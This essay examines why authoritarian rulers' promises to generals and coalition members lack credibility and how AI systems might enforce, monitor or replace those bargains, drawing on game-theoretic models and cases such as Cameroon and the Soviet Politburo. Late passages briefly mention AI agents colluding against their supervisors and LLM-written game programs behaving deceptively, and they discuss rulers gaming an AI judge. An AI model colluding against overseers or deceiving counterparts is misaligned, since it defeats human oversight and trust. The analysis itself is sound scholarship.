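# AI systems as commitment devices between rulers and their supporters

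## Why can supporters not simply rely on a ruler's promises?

A commitment device is an arrangement by which someone makes breaking his own promise impossible or harmful to himself, so that other people can rely on it. A borrower who hands over the deeds of his house as security is using one. Authoritarian rulers, whom neither free elections nor independent courts can remove, have never had a dependable one for dealing with the ruling coalition, the army commanders, security chiefs, party leaders and financiers who keep them in power. Artificial intelligence (AI) could strengthen these supporters' position by enforcing the ruler's promises or revealing when he breaks them. It might also weaken their position by doing the work they do now, because he would then have little reason to promise them anything.

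### The general and the ministry

Suppose a politician who wants to seize power promises a general the ministry of defence, with its money and appointments, in return for the support of his troops. On the night of the coup the politician has every reason to mean it, because he needs the troops. A year later he controls the treasury, has put his own men in the palace guard and knows which officers dislike the general. The general did his part all at once and cannot take it back, but keeping the promise costs the ruler money every year and leaves an armed man close to the throne. A prudent general will foresee this before he commits his troops.

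A ruler and his supporters face a commitment problem: both would like his promises to be believable, but he will gain by breaking them when the time comes to keep them. Breaking a promise after the other side has done its part is called reneging.

*Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) models the problem as a short game between a dictator and a potential rival inside his coalition. The rival moves first, either investing in the existing regime or spending an amount *c* on a conspiracy (links with army factions, recruits, weapons). The dictator then grants or refuses a concession worth *t*, and finally the rival rebels or stays quiet. Holding office is worth *O*, the discounted value of all its future benefits. A conspiracy gives the rival a fraction *f* of that value even if he never rebels. If he does rebel, at a further cost *r*, he wins with probability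 *v*. Without a conspiracy, he has no chance of winning.

If the rival is loyal, the dictator keeps *O* − *t* by paying him and *O* by not paying, so he does not pay, and the rival gets nothing for his loyalty. A rival who has conspired gets *fO* − *c* if he stays quiet and *vO* − *c* − *r* if he rebels. A concession adds the same *t* to both amounts, so he rebels whenever (*v* − *f*)*O* is larger than *r*, whether or not he is paid. The dictator therefore does not pay him either.

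Suppose, for illustration, that *O* is 100, *f* is 0.2, *v* is 0.5, *c* is 10 and *r* is 15. The ally gets 0 from loyalty, 10 from a quiet conspiracy and 25 from a rebellion, so he rebels, and the dictator's expected share falls to at most 50. If the dictator could bind himself to give the ally 30 for staying loyal, the dictator would keep 70 and both would be better off. The bargain fails because once the ally has chosen loyalty, the dictator would rather keep all 100.

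The players meet only once in this game, so it leaves out how much a ruler values his reputation among his other supporters. This omission matters, and Roger Myerson's model, which comes next, starts from it. But the game does isolate the dictator's choice after his ally has made himself harmless, which is what a commitment device would have to change.

### No court above the ruler

Business partners with the same problem can sign a contract that a court will enforce. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023), a review of the research on bargains between rulers and their allies, explains why they cannot do the same by quoting two premises from the political scientist Milan Svolik's book *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). The first is that dictatorships have no independent authority that can enforce agreements among the main political actors. The second is that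 violence is always present in authoritarian politics as the final arbiter of conflicts. A judge may order a dictator to honour his word, but the only people with the guns to make him obey are parties to the dispute.

By Svolik's count, insiders removed about two-thirds of the rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Popular uprisings, assassins and foreign armies together removed far fewer.

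Coups have since become rarer. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that coups ended the rule of about half of all autocrats who left office in the 1960s and 1970s, but of fewer than 10 per cent in the last decade of the data. The share who fell to mass revolt rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War. These percentages are not directly comparable with Svolik's two-thirds, because he excludes rulers who died in office or left by regular procedure, and he counts removal by any insiders, while they count only illegal seizures of power by the military.

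A ruler can make coups rarer by weakening everyone able to carry one out, so the decline in coups does not prove that rulers' promises have become more believable. Timoneda et al. studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that rulers who survive a coup attempt then quickly take power from their own coalition. A failed coup gives the ruler a motive and an opportunity to do so.

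Niger offers a recent but imperfect example. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded the guard of the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and overthrew him in 2023. On 29 August 2026, soldiers of Tchiani's own army fought his loyalists for several hours in the capital. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), by a scholar of coups, connects the revolt with the junta's failure to deliver the security it had promised. Thirteen days after the revolt, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), Tchiani replaced his chief of staff, a senior member of the junta. The sequence looks like the one that Timoneda and his co-authors describe. But the men who revolted were mostly young soldiers from the front, angry about how the war was going, and their grievance differed from that of a minister who has lost his promised share.

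### Paying supporters and sharing power with them

Rulers give their supporters cabinet posts, contracts, cars and seats in parliament. Meng and colleagues argue that most research has looked at how rulers divide these benefits, and too little has looked at what stops rulers from taking them back. They reserve the term power sharing for deals that both divide the spoils of rule and shift power, so that the ruler faces consequences if he reneges. A deal that only divides the spoils is a spoils transfer.

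The oil states of the Arabian Peninsula are a clear example of a spoils transfer. In Saudi Arabia and its neighbours, citizens receive well-paid public jobs and in return forgo political organisation. The jobs are valuable, and the state may provide them for decades, but they give citizens no means of punishing a ruler who abolishes them. Two deals can therefore pay supporters the same amount but differ in whether supporters can punish a ruler who breaks the deal.

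Meng and colleagues distinguish institutional from coercive enforcement of a ruler's promises. A ruler shares power through institutions when he lets others set part of the agenda or submits to a third party such as a court. After England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament voted budgets for one year at a time and controlled military funding, so the Crown could not pay for its government without Parliament's cooperation. Courts also occasionally rule against autocrats. The review's strongest case is the American South between the 1890s and the 1960s, where the Democratic Party ran one-party states but still had to obey the US Supreme Court, even when it struck down whites-only primaries in 1944. That case rather supports Svolik, because the court could bind those state governments as parts of a larger country, and a national dictator has no federal government over him.

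A ruler who wants to be believed may offer to be bound by a parliament or a party, but nobody believes the offer because he could easily close the parliament or pack it with loyalists. Meng and colleagues call this the Catch-22 of weak institutions. Robert Powell, one of those colleagues, developed the idea in an earlier model, where a ruler and a challenger can agree on a permanent share of the budget, but the ruler can secretly undermine the deal while it is taking effect. If such sabotage is likely enough to succeed, the challenger rejects the deal at the start. After Sudan's change of regime in 2019, the military promised elections within 39 months. According to the review, the reason to doubt that promise was that no institution could constrain the officers.

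Magaloni sees the ruling party as an institution that can solve the commitment problem in her game. If the party controls appointments and looks likely to last, a loyal ally who gets nothing today can expect an office later. Meng and colleagues are more guarded. A party that existed before the regime took power may have its own base and constrain the leader, but one that a sitting president founded usually serves him, and many ruling parties do not outlive their founder.

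A ruler who accepts binding institutions can also lose far more than he meant to give, because a small concession may give its recipients the means to demand another. The review calls this a snowball effect, and a ruler who foresees it may refuse the first concession.

Where institutions are weak, supporters need some force of their own. A parliament or council can help them use it together by letting them learn of a ruler's breach and agree on punishment. The ruler can also let them keep guns. In Meng and colleagues' analysis, a defence minister other than the ruler receives the usual perks of office and has direct contact with troop commanders, so he can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to displace him. The imagined general was therefore wise to ask for that ministry. Rulers value the post too. After Mali's defence minister, General Sadio Camara, died during an insurgent offensive in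 April 2026, the junta leader Assimi Goïta took it himself. *Mali's Military Leader Is Consolidating Power. Why This Is Dangerous* (allAfrica, 2026) grants that this looks like a practical wartime measure, but treats it as part of a longer concentration of authority around one man.

However, a minister who has troops to defend his share of power could also use them to seize the presidency, even if the ruler has kept his promises. Meng and colleagues therefore describe coercive power sharing as a double-edged sword. The Kurdish militia in northern Iraq made it harder for Baghdad to go back on deals over regional autonomy. When the central government was weak, after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the same militia helped the region become independent in practice, though not formally.

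Whether sharing power makes a ruler safer on balance depends on the case, and scholars of postcolonial Africa disagree about it. Philip Roessler expects rulers' promises to rival ethnic groups to remain weak, so a place in government mainly puts those groups in a better position to stage a coup. Anne Meng expects some concessions to secure the recipients' future share well enough that they don't want to stage a coup.

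According to the review, supporters can rely on a ruler's promise to share only if several conditions hold at once. They must be able to punish him if he refuses to share, and they must be content to leave him alone if he does. The ruler must also be willing to live with less money and less freedom, and he may not be, even when sharing would keep him in office for life. Jack Paine, the review's third author, has shown in a model that a ruler may prefer to keep everything now and weaken his rivals, even though this would probably lead to a revolt in the distant future.

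### Where AI could enter the bargain

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. Training sets the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it, or change its behaviour by training it further. An AI agent is a model that is connected to tools, such as a bank's payment system or a drone's controls, and pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one.

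One of three roles an AI system could play between a ruler and his coalition is that of an enforcer, with the authority and means to carry out their bargain, including any penalties, without the ruler's consent. If he dismissed the general in breach of their agreement, the system might release funds to the general or block the ruler's orders to the army. This would supply the independent authority that Svolik finds missing. If the system acted only on a breach, it might also protect the general's share without giving him an army he could use to overthrow the ruler. But an AI enforcer, like a parliament, can't make a ruler's promises credible if he can easily disable it, for example by retraining it or cutting its power.

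An AI system used as a monitor would report what has happened and leave the punishing to people. It could watch the ruler on behalf of his supporters, so that he could not cheat one of them without the others finding out. It could also watch the supporters on behalf of the ruler, and they would not have to agree to this.

AI's remaining role is to replace the supporters themselves. Surveillance already shows how monitoring can turn into replacement. Kling, in *1984 finally has arrived*, quotes Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Joseph Wright on the savings that AI offers a despot: software that reads messages and tracks movements needs no salary and can cover more people than human informers. If machines could also guard the palace, command the troops and run the ministries, the general would have no support left to withhold. He could no longer punish a ruler who refused to share power, and in the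 framework of Meng and colleagues, a calculating ruler who faces no such threat keeps the power and the money for himself.

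## What makes a ruler keep his word when nobody can force him to?

A ruler who cheats one supporter may still need the others the next time a rival tries to overthrow him. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson uses a model to show that how far this need can hold a ruler to his promises depends on whether the other supporters hear of the betrayal and how soon they can punish him for it.

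### What a captain costs

In Myerson's model, an island yields revenue *R* a year to whoever rules it. Challengers arrive at random, on average λ a year, and the ruler has to fight each one. He needs captains to bring troops into battle (Myerson notes that they could equally be precinct captains who deliver votes). Supporting the ruler in a battle costs each captain *c*, whether his side wins or loses. Between battles the ruler can collect the revenue without the captains' help, so he is tempted to stop paying them.

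If the ruler has *n* captains and his rival has *m*, the ruler wins with probability

*p*(*n*|*m*) = *n*ˢ / (*n*ˢ + *m*ˢ).

Equal forces have an even chance of winning. The exponent *s* measures how much a numerical advantage matters. When *s* is 1.5, a ruler with twice as many captains as his rival wins about 74 per cent of the time.

A captain bears his cost now and receives his wage *y* only if his side wins. Victory brings him the wage until the next challenger arrives. Such a stream of income is worth *y*/(δ + λ) today, where δ is the rate at which people discount future money. Dividing by δ allows for impatience, and adding λ allows for the chance that a new challenger will soon interrupt the payments. The next battle adds nothing to this value, because at the lowest acceptable wage it will again be only just worth fighting. So the captain fights if *p* times *y*/(δ + λ) is at least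 *c*, and the smallest wage that will bring him to the battlefield is

*Y* = *c*(δ + λ) / *p*.

In Myerson's numerical example, *R* is 90, δ is 0.05, λ is 0.2 (one challenger every five years on average), *c* is 5 and *s* is 1.5. When the two forces are equal, the wage is 5 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 2.5. Receiving that wage until the next challenge is worth 10, and a 50% chance of getting it just covers the cost of 5.

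Because *p* is in the denominator, captains in a large army will fight for less than captains in a small one. Each captain therefore has a selfish interest in how the ruler treats the rest. If the ruler secretly stops paying some of them, they will stay home next time, and those who turn up will be more likely to lose.

### Who finds out, and what they can do

If a ruler could break promises without any reaction, even from his victims, nobody would ever fight for him. Myerson therefore defines an absolute ruler as one who deals with each captain separately. A captain he cheats will not fight for him again, but the other captains do not hear of it.

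An absolute ruler can quietly dismiss some of the captains he has hired. If he and his rivals each have 30 captains, and he has hired his at 2.5 each, he would do best to keep only about 21 of them, even on the eve of a battle. The captains can foresee this. An army of 21 would win only 36 per cent of its battles against 30, so they would want about 3.4 each, which would give the ruler even more reason to dismiss some of them. In this example, he can't credibly recruit a single captain once his rivals have more than about 12.

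A ruler can make his promises more credible by bringing his captains together. Myerson uses the word "court" for any regular gathering where supporters learn how the ruler has treated each of them and can withdraw their support together. Nobody has to accuse the ruler aloud, since a captain's absence may be enough to warn the others. A captain whom the ruler pays as promised has no reason to invent a grievance, because he expects to gain from the arrangement and would lose that gain if everyone deserted.

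Myerson calls a court weak if its members cannot start a challenge against the ruler themselves and can only agree not to fight for him when the next challenger comes. A ruler who cheats them keeps the whole revenue until then, which is worth 90/0.25, or 360. If he keeps his word to 30 captains, he has 15 a year left for himself and an even chance of surviving each challenge, which is worth 100 by Myerson's formula. He would therefore rather cheat, and the captains know it. Software that told every captain about a breach the moment it happened would, by itself, give them no more than a weak court.

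A weak court works worst when outsiders seldom threaten the ruler. The largest share of revenue he can credibly promise his captains is *p*λ/(δ + λ), which in the example is 40 per cent when the two sides are equal. If challengers came once in fifty years instead of once in five, the share would fall to 14 per cent, because the only punishment the captains could impose would be so far in the future that the ruler would hardly care about it.

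If the ruler cheats in a strong court, his captains lose confidence in him, a challenge follows at once, and he falls. Cheating would leave him with nothing, so he prefers the 100 he gets by paying. The table gives the limits Myerson calculates for his example.

| Kind of rule | What happens when the ruler cheats one captain | Size of rival force above which he can recruit nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | That captain stops fighting for him | About 12 captains |
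| Weak court | All captains desert him at the next challenge | About 16 captains |
| Strong court | All captains desert him and he faces a challenge at once | About 38 captains |

### Why a ruler would create a body that can depose him

A man who already held the island and feared nobody would have no use for a strong court. Someone who still has to win the island, or expects to defend it, needs one because he competes with other would-be rulers for captains. If they have strong courts and he doesn't, only they can raise armies.

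Myerson looks for the size of army at which neither side would want a different one, given what the other has. In the example, it is 30 captains on each side. At 2.5 each they cost 75, or 83 per cent of the island's revenue, and the ruler keeps 15. In quiet years he would like to dismiss some of them, because with about 23 captains his prospects would be worth 108.6 instead of 100. The strong court stops him, and if it could not, he would never have had 30 captains. An absolute ruler, or one with a weak court, cannot recruit anyone against rivals with 30 captains, or even against much weaker ones.

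Myerson proves that the result holds whenever *s* is above roughly 0.76, not just for these particular numbers, so it fails only if extra troops add very little to an army's chances. The result depends much more on his assumption that every regime will eventually face a serious challenge in which its captains must fight willingly.

Even a strong court cannot help a leader whom nobody expects to win. A leader with 6 captains against 30 would have to pay each of his captains more than 14, and the island's entire revenue would not cover that. So each captain joins only if he expects enough others to join.

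The captains must also be hard to replace. Myerson notes that an absolute ruler who could replace any captain at no cost would have no incentive to pay any of them. His absolute ruler can recruit newcomers only because replacing a captain is expensive: he has to win each newcomer's confidence with an advance, which in the example amounts to five years' wages. Members of a court likewise need to watch whom the ruler recruits, since he could otherwise replace them and not pay what he owed. Machines that could fight for him would give him replacements that no court had approved.

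### Shared expectations or real power?

The captains in a strong court can bring the ruler down, so in principle they could demand more than 2.5 each and even take the 15 that he keeps. Myerson argues that each captain keeps supporting the ruler as long as he expects the others to, and that the court's customs determine what they all regard as a breach. If the custom were equal shares, the ruler would become one member of an oligarchy. Every recruit would then cost the existing members a full share, so they would keep their group small. In the example, competing oligarchies settle at 18 captains each, compared with 30 for rulers with strong courts.

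Myerson also traces the ruler's authority over the population to shared expectations. Suppose two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. If both claim the harvest, they fight and both lose. If only one claims it, he gains and the other loses nothing. If everyone on the island believes that the ruler decides who may harvest which field, the peasant he names will claim the harvest, and the other will expect this and give way. The ruler can then charge for his decision without using soldiers. He needs force only when a challenger disputes his position, which is why Myerson can assume that the ruler manages without his captains between challenges.

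On this view, a constitution can bind a ruler if his supporters would react to a violation of it as they would if he cheated one of them. The best-known case of rules that made a government's word believable is England after the Glorious Revolution. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the institutions created after 1688 let the English government credibly commit to respecting property rights.

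Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, class both works as explanations based on norms of collective action, and doubt that norms decide whether people join a rebellion in which they could lose everything. They look instead to what they call political facts, such as who controls how much power and what each ally gains by staying loyal.

Boix and Svolik begin with allies who know exactly what a challenger would give them for deserting the ruler. Over a wide range of offers, the rebellion succeeds if the allies expect it to succeed and fails if they expect it to fail, much as in Myerson's court. Boix and Svolik then have each ally hear of the offer privately and with a small error, as people who plot in secret probably would. This leaves only one equilibrium, in which each ally rebels if the offer he has heard of is better than ρ(*b* + *r*), where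 *b* is what he gets for staying loyal, *r* is the punishment for a failed rebellion and ρ is the fraction of allies who must desert for the rebellion to succeed.

The fraction ρ depends on the ruler's own strength. Suppose governing requires 60 per cent of the power in the country. A ruler who has 10 per cent himself needs allies with another 50. The remaining 40 per cent belongs to people outside his coalition, so a challenger with their support needs another 20 from the ruler's allies, or two-fifths of them. If the ruler has 30 per cent himself, he needs allies with only 30, and the challenger must win over two-thirds of them. With *b* at 1 and *r* at 0.5, an ally of the weaker ruler would rebel for any offer above 0.6, while an ally of the stronger one would rebel only for an offer above 1. On this calculation, which does not depend on court customs, the stronger ruler can break his promises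 more safely.

The two accounts are more alike than this suggests. Myerson's captains matter because they win battles, so the balance of power is present in his model too. Boix and Svolik also see a use for councils and parliaments, which reduce the secrecy that lets a ruler lie about how much there is to share. But they think such bodies work only when the allies could really overthrow him, and they kept this condition in the version published in 2013. Their model also predicts a single outcome only because each ally has private and slightly different information. If everyone knew the challenger's offer, the outcome would again depend on what the allies believed the others would do.

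As evidence, Boix and Svolik follow the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. By the end of the purges of 1936–38, Stalin had enough power to rule alone. The committee's formal rules hardly changed, but Stalin chose who attended, when and where they met, and what they discussed, often late at night and without minutes. The Second World War gave his associates some independence again, but he attacked them to take it back as soon as the war ended. Between 1950 and 1952, when his failing health often kept him away from Moscow, the others met without him about forty times a year, with regular committees and agendas. After his death in 1953, these habits became the basis of a revived collective leadership. In 1957, its members suspected Nikita Khrushchev of planning to get rid of several of them and were able to move against him, though he stayed in power.

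This history suggests that regular meetings alone cannot restrain a ruler. Stalin's colleagues sat in the same committee under much the same rules before and after the purges, but the committee could constrain him only before them. But Myerson classes the regimes of Stalin and Ivan the Terrible as absolutism, in which a tyrant spreads so much suspicion that his captains cannot act together, even if they meet regularly. The purges both weakened Stalin's allies and gave them reason to fear one another, so the Soviet case cannot show which effect mattered more.

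Myerson adds that nobody would help a man to power if they expected him to rule like Stalin, and concludes that such tyrannies arise only when early supporters misjudge their leader. This is a serious exception for supporters deciding whether to trust a ruler, because the models assume they can foresee how he will behave once he is secure, and Stalin's early allies evidently could not.

### Offices that give supporters power of their own

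Most dictatorships have institutions on paper. In *Accessing the state*, Meng (2019) reports that between 1946 and 2008 autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time, a legislature 85 per cent of the time and a constitution 93 per cent of the time. Yet 44 per cent of leadership changes in those years were not peaceful, and 61 per cent of the ruling parties that held power between 1946 and 2010 did not survive their founder's death or departure.

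Anne Meng argues that an institution binds a ruler only if it gives other members of the elite access to the state, through posts such as vice-president, minister of defence or minister of finance. The holder of such a post gains money, followers and prestige, and other supporters come to see him as the obvious person to rally around if the ruler breaks his word. The post thus changes the real balance of power, as Boix and Svolik require, and gives supporters a shared idea of whom to follow, which Myerson's captains need.

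A ruler who makes such an appointment, in Meng's words, "hands the (figurative) sword to someone else while pointing it at herself". In the working version of the article, Meng uses a two-period game to explain why a ruler would do this. A ruler and an ally divide a revenue of 1 in each period. The ally can accept the ruler's offer or fight, and whoever wins the fight takes everything from then on, less what the fighting destroys. The ally's chance of winning changes at random from one period to the next.

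Suppose that fighting destroys a tenth of the revenue, and that the ally's chance of winning can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 and starts at 0.85. Fighting at once is worth 0.85 × 0.9 × 2, or 1.53, to the ally. The ruler can give him all of the first period's revenue, which is 1, but in the second period will pay only as much as the ally could get by fighting then, on average about 0.41. The total of 1.41 is less than 1.53, so the ally fights while he is strong.

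The ruler can prevent this by giving the ally an office that makes him permanently more dangerous. If the office keeps the ally's chance of winning at or above about 0.28, the ally's expected payment in the second period rises to 0.53, and he accepts. The ruler can then expect 0.47 over the two periods, compared with 0.27 if they fought.

By this reasoning, a ruler who is weak today but will probably be strong tomorrow has to give away the most, like the politician on the night of the coup. One who will probably stay weak can give away less, because his allies know they will still be able to demand what he promised them. A ruler who is strong from the beginning gives away nothing.

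In Meng's game, the ruler cannot take the office back before the second period, though in practice he may well try. Meng answers that an office-holder builds his own following over time, which suggests that a minister is easiest to dismiss in his first months, before the appointment has changed much. England's Parliament had a similar problem, since a king who granted it a say over policy might later withdraw it. Meng follows the political scientist Gary Cox, who finds part of the answer in the control over the budget that Parliament gained after 1688.

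Meng's two examples are Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, which both became independent in 1960. Ahmadou Ahidjo, Cameroon's first president, was a former colonial official whom the French had encouraged to run, and he was deeply unpopular when he took office. He gave out government posts to win support. Charles Assale, the leader of a regional party, became prime minister of East Cameroon in return for backing him, and politicians from Ahidjo's own region and ethnic group did not hold most of the ministries. In 1975 Ahidjo appointed Paul Biya prime minister, which made Biya his constitutional successor. Ahidjo retired voluntarily in 1982, and Biya took over as the constitution provided.

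Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire came to power as a national hero who had proposed the bill that abolished forced labour in France's African colonies. He was rich enough to pay for his own campaigns, and no other politician in the country had comparable standing. He often left the posts of vice-president and defence minister empty, and he gave each major ethnic group a place in the cabinet but kept out its most prominent politicians. He designated a successor, Henri Konan Bédié, only near the end of his rule, and died in office in 1993. The military overthrew Bédié six years later.

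The two cases were picked to illustrate the model, so they cannot test it, but they do suggest who benefits from sharing power. Cameroon had the more orderly succession. Houphouët-Boigny shared very little power but governed for 33 years, eleven more than Ahidjo, so his refusal to share it did not drive him from office. He could refuse partly because French officials ran much of his administration, which meant he did not have to hand it to Ivorian politicians who might have used it against him.

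## Could an AI system hold power in escrow and enforce the bargain?

An AI enforcer needs some power over the ruler to protect a minister who has no troops of his own. The ruler and the factions in his coalition would place money, weapons codes or other sources of power with the system, which would use them only against a party that broke the agreement. The system would have no relatives to promote or career to protect, and if it were built well, ruling would not be one of its goals.

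In commerce, an escrow agent holds a buyer's money and pays the seller once the seller has delivered. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents an automatic version for deals between AI agents. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros and excludes hotels rated below 7 out of 10. A program called the Airlock holds the family's passport and a fee of 300 euros. The Airlock makes each booking only if the agent supplies a correct mathematical proof that the booking respects the contract. Once the agent proves that it has the rooms and the visa, the Airlock pays the fee, and the family cannot stop it. If the consulate refuses the visa or thirty days pass, the money goes back to the family.

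A similar contract could protect the general who lends his troops to a coup. The politician would deposit a large sum before the coup, and the general would receive it if he lost his ministry. But it would be harder for a political enforcer than for the Airlock to record the terms, detect a breach, judge disputed cases and carry out the penalty.

### The four tasks

A constitution or a computer program can record the terms of a bargain, including any mistakes in them. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't say that the dates must match, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still deliver a useless trip. A ruler would look for such gaps on purpose. If he had promised the general the ministry of defence, he could leave the general in that post and move the troops to the ministry of the interior. AI could help find the gaps before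 anyone signs. Ciliberto and colleagues propose, but have not tested, systems that would explain each clause in ordinary language and search for outcomes that comply with it but that nobody wanted.

A constitution cannot detect a breach, so people have to notice it and complain. A fixed program can detect a breach by itself, but only in the data it receives. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the systems that AI agents would need to deal with one another, explains this limit for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically. A smart contract is no use for an agreement about a building's condition unless a reliable digital source reports that condition. An AI system could interpret untidy evidence such as orders, photographs and testimony better than a fixed program could, but it would still depend on whoever supplied the evidence.

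The parties may also have good reasons to hide the evidence. A general who lets the ruler count his troops to show that he has kept to an agreed limit also shows the ruler how to defeat them. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies AI agents that run in secure hardware and can commit to forgetting what they have seen. Unlike a human inspector, who can't prove that he has forgotten anything, an enforcer of this kind could inspect the general's troop lists, report only whether he was over the limit and delete the rest.

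AI would help most in cases the terms of the bargain do not cover. Suppose the ruler has promised not to dismiss the general, and then sends him abroad for a year of medical treatment he never asked for. A fixed program that checks the register of ministers would detect no breach. A human judge would recognize that the ruler had broken the promise, but the ruler could bribe or threaten the judge. An AI judge might understand the case equally well and have nothing to lose by ruling against the ruler.

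Ciliberto and colleagues provide for a limited version of such a judge. When a clause calls for judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties choose an AI model and its instructions when they sign, and agree to accept its verdict. The Airlock records the verdict, so no party can keep asking until it gets an answer it prefers. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on how long AI-run institutions could last, takes the idea much further. Before the agreement began, the AI system could discuss hypothetical cases with the parties at length to learn what they meant. The institution would then store a copy and start it afresh for each dispute, so that no party could gradually win it over. In important cases, several copies could hear the evidence in different orders, and a verdict that changed with the order would suggest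 a problem.

A ruler could practise on a fixed AI judge in a way he could not with a human one. The parties will want to examine the model before they trust it, and if the ruler has a copy, his lawyers could try thousands of versions of the same story until they found one that reliably won. Ciliberto and colleagues foresee a milder form of this, in which a hotel writes its description to score well with the model that rates it. They suggest testing the model on misleading cases and limiting the evidence it receives, but they accept that nobody has yet shown how well this works.

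The Airlock can block a forbidden booking without needing a penalty, because the travel agent runs inside it and can act only through the tools that the contract provides. A ruler, however, can act outside the system. If the system refuses to record the general's dismissal, the ruler can send soldiers to arrest him. A constitution can do nothing about this, and a fixed program can impose only the penalties that its programmers thought of. An AI enforcer could respond to a move that nobody had listed, for example by freezing the accounts of the unit that made the arrest. But the more freedom it has to choose penalties, the less the parties can predict them.

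### Programs that read each other

A general with troops may also be tempted to cheat. Suppose that a ruler and a faction each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep the bargain or betray the other. Each cell of the table lists the ruler's payoff first and the faction's second.

| | Faction keeps faith | Faction betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler keeps faith | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
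| Ruler betrays | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the faction does, the ruler gains by betraying it. He gets 5 instead of 3 if it keeps its side of the bargain, and 1 instead of 0 if it betrays him. The same is true for the faction, so both betray and get 1, although they could have had 3 each by keeping the bargain. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Each side could instead leave its decision to a computer program that can read the other side's program before it acts. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) recounts that McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Tennenholtz in 2004 all described the same simple program for this situation. It keeps the bargain if the other program is identical to itself and betrays otherwise. If both sides submit this program, both get 3. If the ruler submits a program that behaves differently, its text must also differ, so the faction's program betrays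 him and he gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the simple program is fragile, because one irrelevant comment in the code of either program would make the two texts differ, and both sides would then betray. Later researchers therefore designed programs that respond to what the other program will do, regardless of how it is written. One such program keeps faith only if it can prove that the other will keep faith with it. Two of these programs will keep faith with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. From the way the programs work, one can prove that *if* there is a proof that both keep faith, then both do. By Löb's theorem, when a statement of that form can be proved,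 so can its conclusion without the "if". Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will keep faith, and acts on it.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another solution, in which each program simulates the other and copies what it does. To stop the simulations from going on forever, each program has a small probability of keeping the bargain without running a simulation. If that probability is 10 per cent, a ruler who always betrays will get 5 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.4. He would get 3 by submitting the same program as the faction.

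None of these programs guarantees cooperation, because if the faction submits a program that always betrays, the ruler can do no better than betray it too. They also rest on strong assumptions. Each side must see the program that will actually run, which for an AI system means obtaining proof that the system is what its supplier claims. Schlegel and Sun note that the method also has problems if someone can modify the code after the other side has inspected it. The program itself must also make the move, because the faction learns little from reading a program that the ruler can override.

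A large AI model is also much harder to understand than a program of a few lines. A faction could have the complete weights of the ruler's system and still not know how it would behave in a crisis. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) therefore study programs that have only partial information about each other in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation sustainable. They regard this as a danger because they worry about AI agents colluding against the people supervising them, but a ruler and a faction would welcome the extra cooperation.

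AI systems can already play such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write programs that played against one another. Some of the programs cooperated and others were deceptive, so a faction should not feel safe just because it can read the ruler's code.

### A device can also enforce an unfair bargain

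*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) showed how much commitment devices could achieve in principle. A device is anything, such as a program, a contract or a lawyer, that chooses a player's move in response to the other player's device. In the paper's divorce example, each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who always fights. If both hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching.

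Each device responds to the other device rather than to the other's final move. Promises that depend on final moves can be impossible to keep together, as when two shops each promise to undercut the other by 50 dollars. They can also fail to guarantee cooperation. If two people each promise "I will keep my word if you keep yours", both have honoured that promise even if neither keeps their word.

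Kalai and colleagues construct a set of commitment devices for any two-player game with a finite number of moves. The devices can support every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what he could guarantee himself whatever the other does. Players may also choose not to use a device and play the original game. In the game between ruler and faction, each side can guarantee itself 1 by betraying, so the devices can support an outcome in which each gets 3, but they can also support far more unequal outcomes.

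The devices reach some of these outcomes by drawing lots. Each side submits the agreed lottery and a number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, which decides the draw. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other cannot influence the result. If the two sides submit different lotteries, both devices switch to punishment.

With such a lottery, the ruler and the faction could agree to a one-third chance that both keep faith and a two-thirds chance that the ruler betrays the faction while it keeps faith with him. The ruler's average payoff would be 4.33 and the faction's would be 1, which is no better for the faction than mutual betrayal. The theorem covers this bargain as well as the equal one. Each side's share depends on how badly the other needs an agreement when they sign, so the general would get better terms by signing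 before he sends his troops.

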